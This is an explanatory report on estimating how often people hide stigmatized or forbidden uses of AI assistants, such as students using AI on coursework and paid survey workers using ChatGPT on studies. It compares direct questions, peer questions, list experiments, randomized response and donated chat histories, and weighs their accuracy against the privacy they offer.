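# Measuring stigmatized and hidden uses of AI assistants without violating user privacy

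## Hidden uses and the ways to count them

AI assistants are programs, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answer requests written in ordinary language. In a February 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), about half of US adults reported using AI chatbots, and roughly one in four reported daily use. People use them for office work, homework and recipes, but also for things they would not mention to a colleague or a parent. For example, a student may hand in an essay that a chatbot drafted, or a lonely person may treat a chatbot as a partner.

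A hidden use is a use of an AI assistant that the user has a reason to conceal, because others look down on it, a rule forbids it, or it is private. Such uses are hard to count because users have a reason not to report them, and the records that could provide a count are the ones users would least want a stranger to read.

### Reasons to conceal

Shame is one reason people hide their use of AI assistants. In *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), a study of 19 computing students, most participants reported hiding their AI use from classmates and instructors. One switched browser tabs near a professor out of embarrassment. Eight of the 19 said they felt comfortable telling close friends or people who already used AI openly, so the same person may admit or deny using AI depending on the audience.

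Workplace rules can also lead people to hide their AI use, even if they feel no shame about it. Almost one in ten UK workers have used an AI tool that their employer bans or would disapprove of, according to a Deloitte survey of 25,000 people reported in Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026). Gloucestershire Police dismissed a staff member who had used AI against the force's rules and had used personal accounts to get around blocked sites. The same article cites a Microsoft report that put unauthorized use at 71%. Much of the gap between the two figures probably comes from differences in what each survey counted as unauthorized.

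People also hide uses that they simply consider private. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash or a divorce may break no rule and feel no shame, and still think it nobody else's business. Survey researchers encountered these distinctions long before chatbots. *Abortion Reporting in the United States*, an assessment of three national fertility surveys, distinguishes between fear of social disapproval, fear of concrete penalties, and dislike of an intrusive question. This matters because a promise of anonymity may reassure a worker who fears dismissal but does little for a person who finds the question itself intrusive.

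People's reasons for hiding AI use also overlap. Du and He (2026), in *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of University Students' Willingness to Disclose AI Use*, surveyed 546 students at universities in China. Students who perceived more stigma, more uncertainty about the rules or more threat to their privacy were also more afraid of negative judgement, and students with more of that fear were less willing to disclose their AI use. The study used a convenience sample and a questionnaire that measured willingness to disclose, not actual disclosure.

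How far people go to conceal a use also varies. *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes passive non-disclosure, in which users don't mention the use but answer honestly if asked, from active concealment, in which they hide it even when asked directly. In an experiment with 300 users, 40% intended to stay silent about using an LLM for a general information search, compared with 72% for tasks such as school work, creative writing and messages to other people. The figures for active concealment were 16% and 54%. A direct survey question can detect use by people who would only stay silent. It may miss those who would actively conceal it, although someone who would lie to a professor might still answer an anonymous questionnaire truthfully.

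In an earlier survey by the same team, 112 of 180 users (62%) reported at least one secret use. This is a poor estimate for the wider population because the sample was small and the team paid participants extra for each additional story.

### What disclosure can cost

People have reason to hide their AI use only if others mind it. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, January 2026) tested whether people mind enough to give up money over it. In the first phase, participants counted emojis in five picture grids and earned 20 pence for each correct answer. Most could press a button to see a language model's answer, which the researchers had confirmed was correct. Judges would later see how often some participants had actually used the button, but for others they would see only the number the participants reported.

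The judges were 491 UK adults from a broadly representative sample. Each received 40 tokens, worth a penny apiece, and could keep them or spend them to destroy the bonuses of first-phase participants who had solved all five grids. Each token spent destroyed five of the target's 100, so a judge could wipe out a £1 bonus for 20 pence. Judges gained nothing by destroying a bonus. Each made 13 decisions, covering every level of use and a comparison person who had no access to the model. The researchers carried out one decision, chosen at random.

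| Grids solved with the model | Average share of bonus destroyed, use visible | Average share destroyed, use self-reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

Judges destroyed about 10% of the bonus even when a person had no access to the model, and they destroyed more with every additional use. When a person had visibly used the model throughout, the median judge destroyed only 20% of the bonus, but a harsher minority raised the mean to 36%.

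Participants who admitted to using the model on every grid lost about 32 pence on average, while those who claimed never to have used it lost about 12, which created a clear incentive to under-report. The judges seem to have suspected under-reporting, because they punished claimed non-use slightly more than visible non-use. However, the difference was under two percentage points, and claimed non-users did not fare significantly worse than people who never had access to the model.

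Counting emojis is very different from writing essays or seeking companionship, and the self-reporting participants could not stay silent, as most people with a secret would. The experiment also concerns a shortcut to earning money. It supports the claim that disclosure can harm the user, but doesn't establish how great the harm would be for a more intimate use.

### Lying, forgetting and not noticing

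Social desirability bias is the tendency to answer survey questions in the way others would approve of. *Determinants of social desirability bias in sensitive surveys* (Krumpal, 2011), a literature review, describes people underreporting acts that others disapprove of and overreporting those that others admire. People could misreport AI use in either direction, since a student facing a cheating rule has reason to say "never" and an employee whose manager prizes AI skills has reason to say "daily".

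People may misreport their AI use because they forget it or never notice it, not only because they want to look good. A person asked about the past year may forget a single conversation in March. When Gallup (2025) surveyed 3,975 US adults in late 2024, 36% said they had used an AI-enabled product in the past week, yet 99% had used at least one of six common products that contain AI. The products included Siri, Google Maps and Instagram, as Semafor reported. Few people would be embarrassed to say they used a map, so the gap comes from not knowing that these products contain AI. It is probably much smaller for chatbots, which people open on purpose.

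Each type of survey error needs a different fix. A shorter recall period helps with forgetting, and concrete examples help people recognize their own use. Researchers can address social desirability bias with list experiments or randomized response, survey designs in which no single answer reveals the sensitive fact, but these designs don't help when respondents have forgotten their use.

### Where the numbers come from

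Self-report means asking people about their use in a survey or an interview. Anyone with a budget can do it. A survey can cover users of every assistant as well as non-users, so it is the natural way to estimate a share of a whole population. Respondents agree to answer the questions and can normally refuse. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults and gives a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points, which accounts for sampling error but not for untrue answers. A sample labeled "representative" may also cover the population less well than the label suggests. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 papers that used surveys about AI and found that 14 claimed representative samples but used the term inconsistently. It also cites an older British case in which one set of survey results put smoking among Bangladeshi women at 1% and another put it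 at 6%.

With data donation, users download their own chat history and give it to researchers. The provider only has to supply the download, which European data protection law (the GDPR) guarantees as a right of access. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) recruited 300 ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and paid $5 for each donated set of conversations. They told donors about the risks and obtained their explicit consent. They did not collect the file with names and email addresses, and promised to delete the data within three years of the project's end. They acknowledge that the conversations themselves may still identify a donor.

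Donated chat histories don't rely on users' memories, but they come only from people willing to share them. Every donor in that study had at least 100 conversations, 61% were men, and four of the 300 were 65 or older. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), which collected histories from users of the role-play service Character.AI, found that donors were more likely than non-donors to be single, had used chatbots for longer and disclosed more about themselves. (The study's text and its table disagree on whether heavier users donated more or less often.) A donated history also covers only one service, so it misses any embarrassing conversations the donor has in another app.

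Only the company that runs an assistant can do aggregate conversation analysis, because only the company holds all users' conversations. Software processes the conversations and produces group-level categories and counts. It may assign conversations to categories fixed in advance, or group similar conversations into clusters and then describe each cluster. Some systems add differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what the output can reveal about any one person. The method can cover users who would never answer a survey or donate their data, but it can't measure their use of competitors' products. Consent is weakest with this method because users have accepted the provider's general terms, but usually nobody asks them about the particular study.

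A provider can also combine surveys with conversation analysis. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) compared users' answers to an 11-question pop-up survey with automated labels of their conversations. The researchers did this because self-reports may reflect how people see themselves more than what they do. The comparison improved accuracy but required linking each survey response to an internal user identifier, which joined two sensitive records about the same person.

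Whether the conversations come from donors or from a provider, someone has to decide which of them show the use being studied, and two careful labellers will sometimes disagree. Cohen's kappa measures their agreement beyond chance. It equals (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>), where p<sub>o</sub> is the share of conversations on which they agree and p<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two labellers who each marked a random 1% of conversations as sensitive would agree on about 98% of them, but their kappa would be about 0.

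### People, conversations and messages

Prevalence, the share of people, conversations or messages that show a given use, is hard to interpret unless the unit is stated. Suppose 100 people hold 100 conversations each, and 30 of those people raise a sensitive matter in one conversation. The use then appears among 30% of people but in only 0.3% of the 10,000 conversations. If every conversation has ten messages and the matter takes up one of them, it appears in 0.03% of messages. All three figures are correct, but a reader who sees only one could think the use is common or negligible, depending on the unit.

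The share of conversations that involve a hidden use does not determine the share of people who have that use. Suppose 100 people each have 100 conversations with an assistant, and 30 of the 10,000 conversations are sensitive. That is 0.3% of conversations, but it could be 30% of people, if 30 people each raised the matter once, or 1%, if one person raised it 30 times. The share of people also depends on how long they are observed. If the 30 conversations come from 30 people and are spread evenly over time, a researcher who looks only at each person's first ten conversations will find about three sensitive ones, from three people. The share of conversations is still 0.3%, but the share of people falls from 30% to 3%.

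The share of people who use an assistant for something can differ from the share of conversations about it, and the size of the gap depends on the dataset. Karnam and colleagues compared their donated histories with WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations from users who knew their chats would be shared. Nearly 95% of WildChat's users had only one conversation in it, so for them the two shares are the same. The 300 donors averaged about 461 conversations each. A use that every donor had tried once would appear in 100% of people's histories but only about 0.2% of conversations. The gap was smaller in the study's results, where 45% of donors said they used ChatGPT for medical advice and health accounted for 10.1% of conversation topics.

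### Why safety teams need the counts

Safety teams have to decide which uses of an assistant deserve testing, special training or a referral to human help. Undercounting a risky use can leave it without safeguards, while overcounting it can justify filters and monitoring that affect people who are doing nothing dangerous. How common a use is can also change from one model to the next. Karnam and colleagues found that health topics were 33% more common, and mental health topics 19% more common, with GPT-4o than with the older GPT-3.5.

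More accurate counts tend to require closer access to material that users want to keep private. In every case, researchers therefore have to check both whether the count is right and whether the method protects the people it counts.

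## Students and AI: direct questions, questions about peers and list experiments

Estimates of AI use in the same setting can differ by as much as 40 percentage points, according to *Underreporting of AI Use* (Ling, Kale and Imas, 2026). Most of these estimates come from surveys that ask people directly about their own use. The researchers suspected that shame leads people to underreport it. They surveyed 338 University of Chicago undergraduates about their own use and other students' use. About 60% said they used AI, while about 90% said the average student did.

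In indirect questioning, researchers ask students about their classmates' chatbot use instead of their own. Students who are embarrassed about using a chatbot can say that others use one without admitting that they do too, so they may answer more honestly about others than about themselves. Answers about others may also be less accurate, because students don't know everything their classmates do.

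### The Chicago survey

The researchers first asked students whether they ever used AI, which systems they used, and on how many days a week. They then asked about other people's use, but published accounts word that question differently, and the versions don't all measure the same thing. The University of Chicago gives the paired questions as "how frequently do you use AI?" and "how frequently do your peers use AI?" Imas, in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), describes the second as a question about a "representative friend", and the Hechinger Report describes it as one about the average student on campus.

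Students also thought others used AI more often than they themselves did. Their most common answer about their own use was zero to one day a week, while their median answer about others was four to five days.

The researchers showed both percentages to 98 other undergraduates and asked them to explain the gap in their own words. Most cited shame and worries about seeming incompetent. Some said that admitting to AI use was like admitting they were lazy or could not do the coursework alone, and one mentioned fear of expulsion. The researchers concluded that social desirability bias was a key reason for the gap. Imas believes the true share is about 90%, partly from seeing ChatGPT open on students' laptops during class, but acknowledges that nobody can confirm this without records of what students do on their computers.

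The follow-up survey shows that students have a motive to hide their use, but not how many did. Its respondents were explaining other people's answers, which they could not check. One respondent proposed the opposite explanation, that a small group of heavy users makes everyone else think most students use AI. Imas's classroom observation may overestimate use in the same way, because a chatbot on a screen is easier to notice and remember than its absence.

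### What the gap can and cannot identify

Suppose the 90% were an estimate of the share of students who use AI. The 30-point gap could then come from users who deny their own use, from respondents who overestimate other students' use, or from both. One number cannot separate the two, so very different campuses would produce the same survey results:

| True share of students who use AI | Users who deny it | Overestimate of peers |
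|---|---|---|
| 60% | none | 30 points |
| 75% | 1 in 5 | 15 points |
| 90% | 1 in 3 | none |

The 90% may be the share of students who answered yes when asked whether the average student uses AI, rather than an estimate of how many students use it. If 60 of every 100 students use AI, the typical student is a user, and everyone who knows this can truthfully answer yes. Honest and perfectly informed students would then produce figures of 60% and 100%. The two figures should match if each student estimates a percentage, because the respondents and their peers belong to the same population. The university's account gives this reason for expecting a match, but it doesn't apply to a yes-or-no question about a typical person.

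The figures for days per week have a similar problem, because they compare a most common answer with a median. If 40 of 100 students used AI on at most one day a week, 30 on four or five days, and 30 on six or seven, the most common answer would be zero to one day and the median would be four to five, even if nobody lied or misjudged anyone. Real use is probably less polarized, but comparing two medians would still have been more informative.

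Answers to other questions about peers are even harder to convert into a percentage of students who cheat. Education Week (2026) reports that about six in ten US teens think students at their school regularly use AI to cheat, but a few persistent cheaters could create that impression. *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025) asked students in a Georgia Tech course whether they knew someone who had cheated. One cheater with 20 friends in the class could produce 20 yeses. The researchers also used this question to make students more comfortable before asking how often, rather than whether, they had cheated themselves.

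### Do students overestimate their peers?

Students have misjudged their peers on subjects other than AI. Prentice and Miller (1993), as summarized in *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), asked 132 Princeton undergraduates how comfortable they were with drinking on campus and how comfortable the average student was. The students rated themselves as less comfortable than they believed others were. The Hechinger Report notes that students also tend to overestimate how many of their peers drink heavily, use drugs or have casual sex. They could similarly overestimate AI use, since they hear others talk about ChatGPT and see it on classmates' screens.

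However, studies that asked students to estimate a share of AI users have not found a 30-point overestimate. Contractor and Reyes (2025), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, analyzed answers from 634 students at Middlebury College, a selective college in Vermont, in the winter of 2024–25. On average, students guessed that 65.2% of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork, about four points more than the 61.6% who reported using it at least occasionally, meaning a few times a month. Including those who used AI only a few times a semester raises the self-reported share to 82.5%, which would make the same guess an underestimate.

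Computing and engineering students in *A Scaffolded GenAI Lab in Early Undergraduate CS* (2025) also seemed to underestimate how many of their peers used AI. About 75% said they used it for homework at least occasionally, but only half thought that at least three quarters of their peers did. In *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025), 80% of high school students said that many or almost all of their classmates used AI in ways their instructors would not approve of, and three quarters admitted having done so themselves.

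Guesses about peers may also reflect the person guessing. *Students' Perception Accuracy of Partners' AI Use* (2026) reviews evidence that people judge others by their own behavior or by an idea of what is typical. At Middlebury, the share of students using AI ranged from 53% to 81% across groups, but the groups' average guesses ranged only from 64% to 69%. A question about peers could therefore produce a nearly correct average but hide most of the differences between groups.

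All of these comparisons depend on self-reports being accurate. If Middlebury students under-reported their own use and also guessed too low for their peers, the gap would still be small. A separate student-run survey there found that 85.2% used AI in their classes, close to the 82.5% that Contractor and Reyes found, but both surveys rely on self-reports and could share the same error. Some under-reporting at Chicago is likely, given how many students describe reasons for it, but the survey doesn't show that the true share was 90%.

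Direct answers may also become more reliable as AI use becomes more normal. Imas expects the shame to fade, as it did with calculators. In a spring 2026 survey at one university, 84% of students said they used generative AI at least once a week (Henricksen and Gallagher, 2026, *Students still think they write better than GenAI*). At most, the other 16% were hiding weekly use.

### How students conceal their use

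A question about peers works better when students can see what their peers do, and many students try to hide their AI use. *Examining Student and Teacher Perspectives on Undisclosed Use of Generative AI* (2025), by Adnin, Pandkar and colleagues, surveyed 97 college students who used chatbots for academic work. Only nine said they always disclosed it. Among the other 88, 54% thought others would judge them, 44% expected a penalty, and 37% felt they were cheating.

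Students often edit a chatbot's text to hide that they used AI. In the survey, 61% said they often or always made significant changes so that the text would not look AI-generated, and 56% said they did so to improve it. A third often or always copied the text almost word for word. The researchers also interviewed 15 students who did not always disclose their AI use, and asked them to share their screens, show old chats and demonstrate how they wrote prompts and edited the responses to hide it. Teachers who try to detect AI use from an assignment's style will probably miss much of this edited work.

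Some students told only certain peers about their AI use, which can make students' guesses about how many peers use AI too high or too low. Students who confide only in other users may come to think that everyone uses AI, while those who hide their use from classmates make AI use look rarer than it is.

Students also argued that they did not need to disclose their use, for example because a chatbot is much like Grammarly, a writing-correction tool. A student who thinks this way might answer "no" to a question about AI without feeling dishonest. The study is better evidence of how students conceal their use than of how many do, because the researchers recruited participants through mailing lists, Slack channels and word of mouth.

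### List experiments

In a list experiment, respondents answer about themselves without revealing their individual answers to the sensitive question. Researchers randomly divide them into a control group, which sees a list of harmless statements, and a treatment group, which sees the same list plus one sensitive statement. Everyone reports how many statements are true of them, but not which ones.

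Suppose five students in the control group report 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 true statements, an average of 1.8, and five students in the treatment group report 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3, an average of 2.0. If the groups are otherwise alike, the harmless statements add the same amount to both averages, so the difference of 0.2 must come from the sensitive statement. The estimated prevalence is therefore 20%, but nobody can tell which students the sensitive statement is true for. With only ten people, the difference could easily be due to chance, so real studies need hundreds or thousands of respondents.

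The calculation assumes that respondents report their true count and that adding the sensitive statement does not change their answers to the others. *Hidden Topics* (2026), a paper that adapts the method to language models, sets out both assumptions. The method does not protect anyone who agrees with every statement, because the highest possible count reveals that they agreed with the sensitive one. Researchers can reduce this risk by including a harmless statement that few people would agree with.

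In *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, Nguyen and Goto (2024) used a list experiment to study cheating with ChatGPT in May 2023, about six months after its release. Their sample was 1,386 undergraduates at Thai Nguyen University in Vietnam. All groups saw four harmless statements, about serving on a class management board, getting a top mark, planning to take summer courses and planning a master's degree. One treatment group also saw a statement about having cheated with ChatGPT in assignments or tests, and another saw one about intending to do so. The control group later answered both sensitive questions directly.

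| | Direct question | List experiment | 95% confidence interval for the list estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had cheated with ChatGPT | 9.6% | 23.7% | 10% to 37% |
| Intended to cheat with ChatGPT | 22.5% | 21.6% | 8% to 35% |

For past cheating, the average count was 1.821 in the control group and 2.058 in the treatment group, which gives the estimate of 23.7%. That is about two and a half times the direct figure, but the 95% confidence interval for under-reporting is wide, running from almost zero to about 28 percentage points.

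The two methods gave nearly the same result for intended cheating. This may be because the university could punish past cheating, with a failed course for a first offense and expulsion for repeated ones, whereas intending to cheat did not yet break any rule. Students at Middlebury also admitted such intentions, with 13.4% telling Contractor and Reyes that they would be likely to use AI even if it were banned.

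The results for smaller subgroups are much less reliable. Nguyen and Goto estimated that about 33% of women in their later years of study had cheated, and that the figure for women in their first two years was 43 percentage points lower. This implies an impossible prevalence of about −10%. Chance differences between the treatment and control groups' answers to the harmless statements can produce such results, especially in small samples.

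The study describes one university when ChatGPT was new, so its figures are a poor guide to cheating today. Researchers still use the method. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, for example, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) gave paid survey workers a version with two lists.

### Randomized response

Randomized response, which Warner introduced in 1965, uses chance to hide individual answers, whereas a list experiment uses a count. In one version, each respondent privately flips a coin. Those who get heads answer the sensitive question truthfully. Those who get tails flip again and say "yes" for heads or "no" for tails. The researcher never sees the coin, so they can't tell whether a "yes" is an admission or the result of the second flip.

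Suppose 1,000 students take part and 200 of them have cheated. About 500 answer truthfully, and 100 of those say "yes". The other 500 answer at random, and 250 of them say "yes". The researcher sees 350 yeses, or 35%. Since the random answers should contribute 25 percentage points, and only half the students answered truthfully, the calculation is:

prevalence = 2 × (observed share of yeses − 0.25)

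This gives 2 × (0.35 − 0.25) = 0.20, which matches the true figure of 20%. Only about 150 of the 350 yeses come from students who cheated, so a "yes" does not show that a student cheated. The same idea underlies differential privacy, which can quantify the protection.

Imas argues that methods that protect individual answers, such as coin flips, work better against fear of other people's disapproval than against private shame. A coin flip can keep the researcher from learning what a particular student did, but it does little for students who don't want to admit the behavior to themselves.

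### What the protection costs

Both designs add noise, so they need many more respondents than a direct question for an equally precise estimate. The table assumes that the true prevalence is 20% and that everyone answers honestly and follows the instructions. For the list experiment, it also assumes that counts vary as much as they did in the Vietnamese study.

| Method | 95% margin of error with 1,000 respondents | Respondents needed to match the direct question |
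|---|---|---|
| Direct question | ±2.5 points | 1,000 |
| Randomized response with a coin | ±5.9 points | about 5,700 |
| List experiment | ±12.9 points | about 27,000 |

The extra noise in a list experiment may be worth accepting if many people would lie when asked directly. A precise estimate of 10% is not much use if the true figure is 25%. But if only 1% of people use AI in a particular way, a list experiment with 1,000 respondents could not distinguish that share from zero.

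Respondents who misunderstand the instructions, or don't trust them, can cause larger errors. In the coin example, suppose one student in ten always says "no" to be safe. The share of "yes" answers would fall from 35% to 31.5%, and the estimated prevalence from 20% to 13%. If everyone ignored the coin and answered truthfully, 20% would say "yes" and the formula would give an estimate of −10%.

Careless answers can also make a list experiment overestimate a rare use. People who pick a number at random will average 2 on a list of four statements and 2.5 on a list of five, and that difference of 0.5 looks like a prevalence of 50%. If 10% of respondents did this and the true prevalence among the rest was 1%, the estimate would be about 6%. A higher estimate from a list experiment therefore doesn't always mean that respondents answered more honestly. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) warn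 in *The Social Desirability Atlas* that methods meant to reduce social desirability bias can confuse respondents or make a question seem more sensitive.

### Misjudging one's own use

People can also misreport their AI use because they don't know how much they rely on it. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 498 US adults four short tasks each, such as adding 27 and 56 or finding a spelling mistake. Participants could use a chatbot below the answer box or ignore it. A separate sample read the tasks and was asked, "If you need to complete the task, how would you prefer to complete it?" They could choose to work independently or with the help of an AI model.

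| Tasks | Said they would prefer to use AI | Used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20% | 38% |
| Harder | 46% | 57% |
| All | 33% | 47% |

The gap was largest for some of the simplest tasks. For five of them, an average of only 2.3% of people said they would choose AI, but between 21% and 54% of those who did the tasks used it. The chatbot didn't save them time overall.

Shame probably doesn't explain most of this gap, since the researchers supplied the chatbot and allowed people to use it. A few people may have been embarrassed to say they would want help with simple arithmetic. Convenience probably mattered more, because it is hard to imagine beforehand how tempting a chatbot right below the answer box will be. Using AI also seems to make people more likely to use it again. In another of the team's experiments, people who had to use AI for two tasks chose it for 44.5% of the next tasks, compared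 with 27.7% among people who had worked alone.

The experiment has limits as a test of self-report. It compared different groups of people, so it can't show how far any individual misjudged their own use. It also counted a single prompt as AI use, even if the person was only curious or checking an answer. And it measured a stated preference, whereas most surveys measure reported past behavior.

Memories of past use can be wrong too. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka et al., 2025) found that people misremember what they created with and without AI. List experiments and randomized response cannot correct these mistakes. To detect them, researchers need a record of what people did.

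## Paid survey workers: self-reports checked against donated chat histories

Sehgal and colleagues obtained such a record for one hidden use of AI, getting help with paid research studies. They studied workers on Prolific, where researchers pay people for their own answers and some forbid AI. Published estimates of how often workers on such sites use AI range from 0% to 35%. Most come from single studies, and they rely on self-reports or on detection software that makes mistakes. Sehgal and colleagues asked one group about their AI use and examined the ChatGPT histories of another.

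| Method | Sample | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 504 workers | Workers who ever used AI on a study | 11.3% |
| Double list experiment | 1,996 workers | Workers who ever used AI on a study | 14.2% |
| Donated histories | 408 workers | Workers who ever used ChatGPT on a study | 68.4% |
| Donated histories | 712,930 submissions | Submissions with help from ChatGPT | 1.0% |

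The last two figures are compatible because one counts workers and the other counts submissions. The 408 workers averaged about 1,750 submissions each, so most of them could have used ChatGPT at some point and still done nearly all their work unassisted. The gap between the surveys and the histories is harder to explain.

### Asking the workers

In July 2026 the researchers surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. The sensitive statement was "I have used ChatGPT or another AI tool to help complete a Prolific study." It covers both permitted and forbidden help, so a worker who agreed with it had not necessarily broken a rule. A random fifth of the sample answered yes or no to the statement.

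Everyone else took part in a double list experiment. Each respondent saw two lists of three harmless statements, such as one about whether their latest study involved audio or video, and reported only how many statements in each list were true. The sensitive statement was added to list A for half the respondents and to list B for the other half, so each half served as the control group for the list it saw unchanged. The researchers calculated the difference in average counts between the two groups for each list, then averaged the two differences.

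This design gets more information from each respondent. With 1,000 respondents, its margin of error would be about 6 points, half that of a single list as noisy as the one in the Vietnamese cheating study. It is still much less precise than a direct question. The list group was four times as large as the direct group, yet its 95% confidence interval ran from 9.7% to 18.7%, compared with 8.7% to 14.3% for the direct question. Matching the direct question's precision would have taken about 5,200 list respondents, ten times as many people as were in the direct group.

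The two estimates differ by 2.9 points, which could easily be chance. Judging from their intervals, the true difference is probably between −2 and 8 points. The survey is therefore consistent with everyone in the direct group answering honestly, but also with about four in ten users denying their use.

Respondents seem to have understood the lists. They had to complete a worked example correctly before continuing, and statistical tests showed no sign that the sensitive statement changed their answers to the harmless ones. About 1% reported that all four statements were true, which revealed that they had used AI.

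### Matching chats to paid work

The donors came from a separate study in the winter of 2026, which recruited experienced Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least once a week. Of the 2,884 people who qualified, 767 donated their ChatGPT history. That summer the researchers invited these 767 to upload their Prolific record, which lists each submission with its start and finish times. 425 did so, and 408 of them had usable submissions. Those 408 were about one in seven of the people who had qualified.

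The invitation did not mention the earlier donation, and the consent form said only that the researchers might use a coded identifier to connect responses to "prior research records". This vagueness probably made the count more accurate, because workers who had used AI on studies had no special reason to stay away. But it also weakened their consent, since the form did not explain that matching their survey responses to their donated chats could reveal AI use on paid work. A university ethics board approved the study.

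The researchers treated each submission as a window of time. They dropped windows longer than two hours, which might be abandoned sessions, and windows outside the period that the worker's ChatGPT history covered. The remaining 712,930 submissions dated from December 2022 to February 2026. Workers sent ChatGPT at least one message during 12,564 of them, or 1.76%.

Overlap in time is weak evidence that a worker used ChatGPT for a study, because the messages may be about something else, such as a recipe. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, therefore classified the overlapping messages, using the study's title as context. An exchange qualified if it concerned the study and ChatGPT supplied content that could answer any part of it. Explaining the instructions did not count, nor did polishing an answer whose substance the worker had already provided. A submission with at least one qualifying exchange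 was marked as assisted, and a worker with at least one assisted submission was counted as having used ChatGPT on a study. The classifier marked 7,100 submissions from 279 workers as assisted.

To check the classifier, the lead author coded a random sample of 100 overlapping submissions by hand. The author's labels matched the classifier's on 88 of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76. That is fairly good agreement, but a single human coder can't show how often two people would have disagreed. The check also can't detect help that left no ChatGPT message in the window, such as help from a different chatbot.

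### Why 1% is firmer than 68%

The classifier's errors could not change the 1% figure by much. Sehgal and colleagues do not report how many of the 12 disagreements were false positives. Applying the same share of errors to every overlapping submission gives a true rate of about 0.8% if all 12 were false positives, or about 1.2% if all 12 were cases the classifier missed. Even if ChatGPT had helped with every overlapping submission, the rate would be only 1.76%.

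A larger uncertainty comes from which workers were in the sample. Of the 408 workers, 21 accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, and without them the rate would fall to 0.4%. The researchers therefore resampled whole workers rather than single submissions, which gave a confidence interval of 0.72% to 1.32%. Treating the 712,930 submissions as independent would have given a misleading margin of error of about 0.02 percentage points.

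The share of workers who ever used ChatGPT is much more sensitive to errors, because a single false positive makes a non-user count as a user. For a worker who never used ChatGPT on a study, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>, where f is the classifier's false-positive rate and n is the number of submissions it judged. The table assumes that errors are independent.

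| False-positive rate | 10 submissions judged | 39 submissions judged | 1,750 submissions judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 83% |
| 1% | 10% | 32% | nearly 100% |
| 5% | 40% | 86% | nearly 100% |

The classifier labeled only the 12,564 overlapping submissions, which came from 325 workers, an average of 39 each. The other 83 workers never messaged ChatGPT during an eligible study, so the classifier could not mislabel them, and the share of ever-users could not exceed 80%. If the classifier had labeled every submission, one error in a thousand would have been enough to make most non-users look like users.

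Overlapping submissions are the hard cases, and the error rate among them is probably well above 1%, so restricting the analysis to them helps less than it might seem. If the 12 disagreements were evenly split, the reported agreement and kappa imply that the classifier wrongly marked about 6 of the 44 submissions in which the human coder saw no help as showing help, a false-positive rate of nearly 14%. At that rate, a non-user who had chatted about other things during ten studies would have about a three-in-four chance of at least one false label. Real errors probably cluster in ambiguous exchanges, so this calculation overstates the risk. A person could resolve this by checking the clearest case for each of the 279 workers.

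The number of ever-users also depends on the length of the record. The 21 heaviest users averaged about 217 assisted submissions, while the other 258 ever-users averaged about ten. Many of those 258 might not have counted as users if the researchers had seen only a few months of their work. Only 13.5% of all donors had help on at least 2% of their submissions.

### Why so few survey respondents said yes

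The survey respondents and the donors were different people. All the donors used ChatGPT at least weekly, compared with 63% of the survey respondents who answered a follow-up question about it. Donors were also more likely to live in the United States (48% versus 24%) and less likely to be 55 or older (8% versus 17%).

How often people use ChatGPT can't explain the whole gap. If only the weekly users in the survey had ever used AI on a study, and had done so at the donors' rate, the share would be 0.63 × 68.4%, or about 43%. That is nearly four times the direct figure and three times the list estimate.

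This rough bound relies on the fragile 68.4%, but classifier error would have to be very large to explain the gap alone. The bound would fall to 11.3% only if the donors' true rate were about 18%, which would make about 206 of the 279 donors classified as ever-users false positives. Differences in experience could account for some of the gap, since a worker with 100 submissions has had fewer chances to use AI than one with 1,750.

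Some differences between the methods should have made the survey figure higher. The survey covered any AI tool and any kind of help, while the histories covered only ChatGPT and the classifier ignored help with wording or instructions. The survey also took place five months after the last of the matched submissions, so workers had more time to try such help.

Shame or fear may have led some workers to deny their use. But if that were the main reason for the gap, the list experiment should have produced a much higher figure than the direct question, and even the top of its interval is only 18.7%. The list experiment doesn't rule out concealment, though, because workers who distrusted the format could have hidden their use in both groups.

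Forgetting fits the numbers better. A worker who asked ChatGPT for one answer two years and a thousand studies ago may not remember it, or may not think of it as help to "complete" a study. If only people who had help on at least 2% of their submissions had said yes, the expected share in the survey would be about 9% (0.63 × 13.5%), close to the 11.3% who did. The match may be a coincidence, but some people probably interpret a question about "ever" as a question about habit. Asking the donors the same question would help to separate these explanations, because researchers could compare each answer with that person's record.

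Rejected submissions would have been a far worse measure of AI use than either survey, because researchers approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions for payment, almost the same share as for unassisted ones. They also paid for all 60 submissions in which the chats showed that the study had explicitly banned AI.

### Asking at the end of the same survey

Workers are unlikely to forget that they used AI if they are asked minutes later. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey about drones in July and August 2025. At the end, they asked participants whether they had used a language model or other AI to fill it out, and promised that the answer would not affect their pay. None of the 150 Prolific participants said yes.

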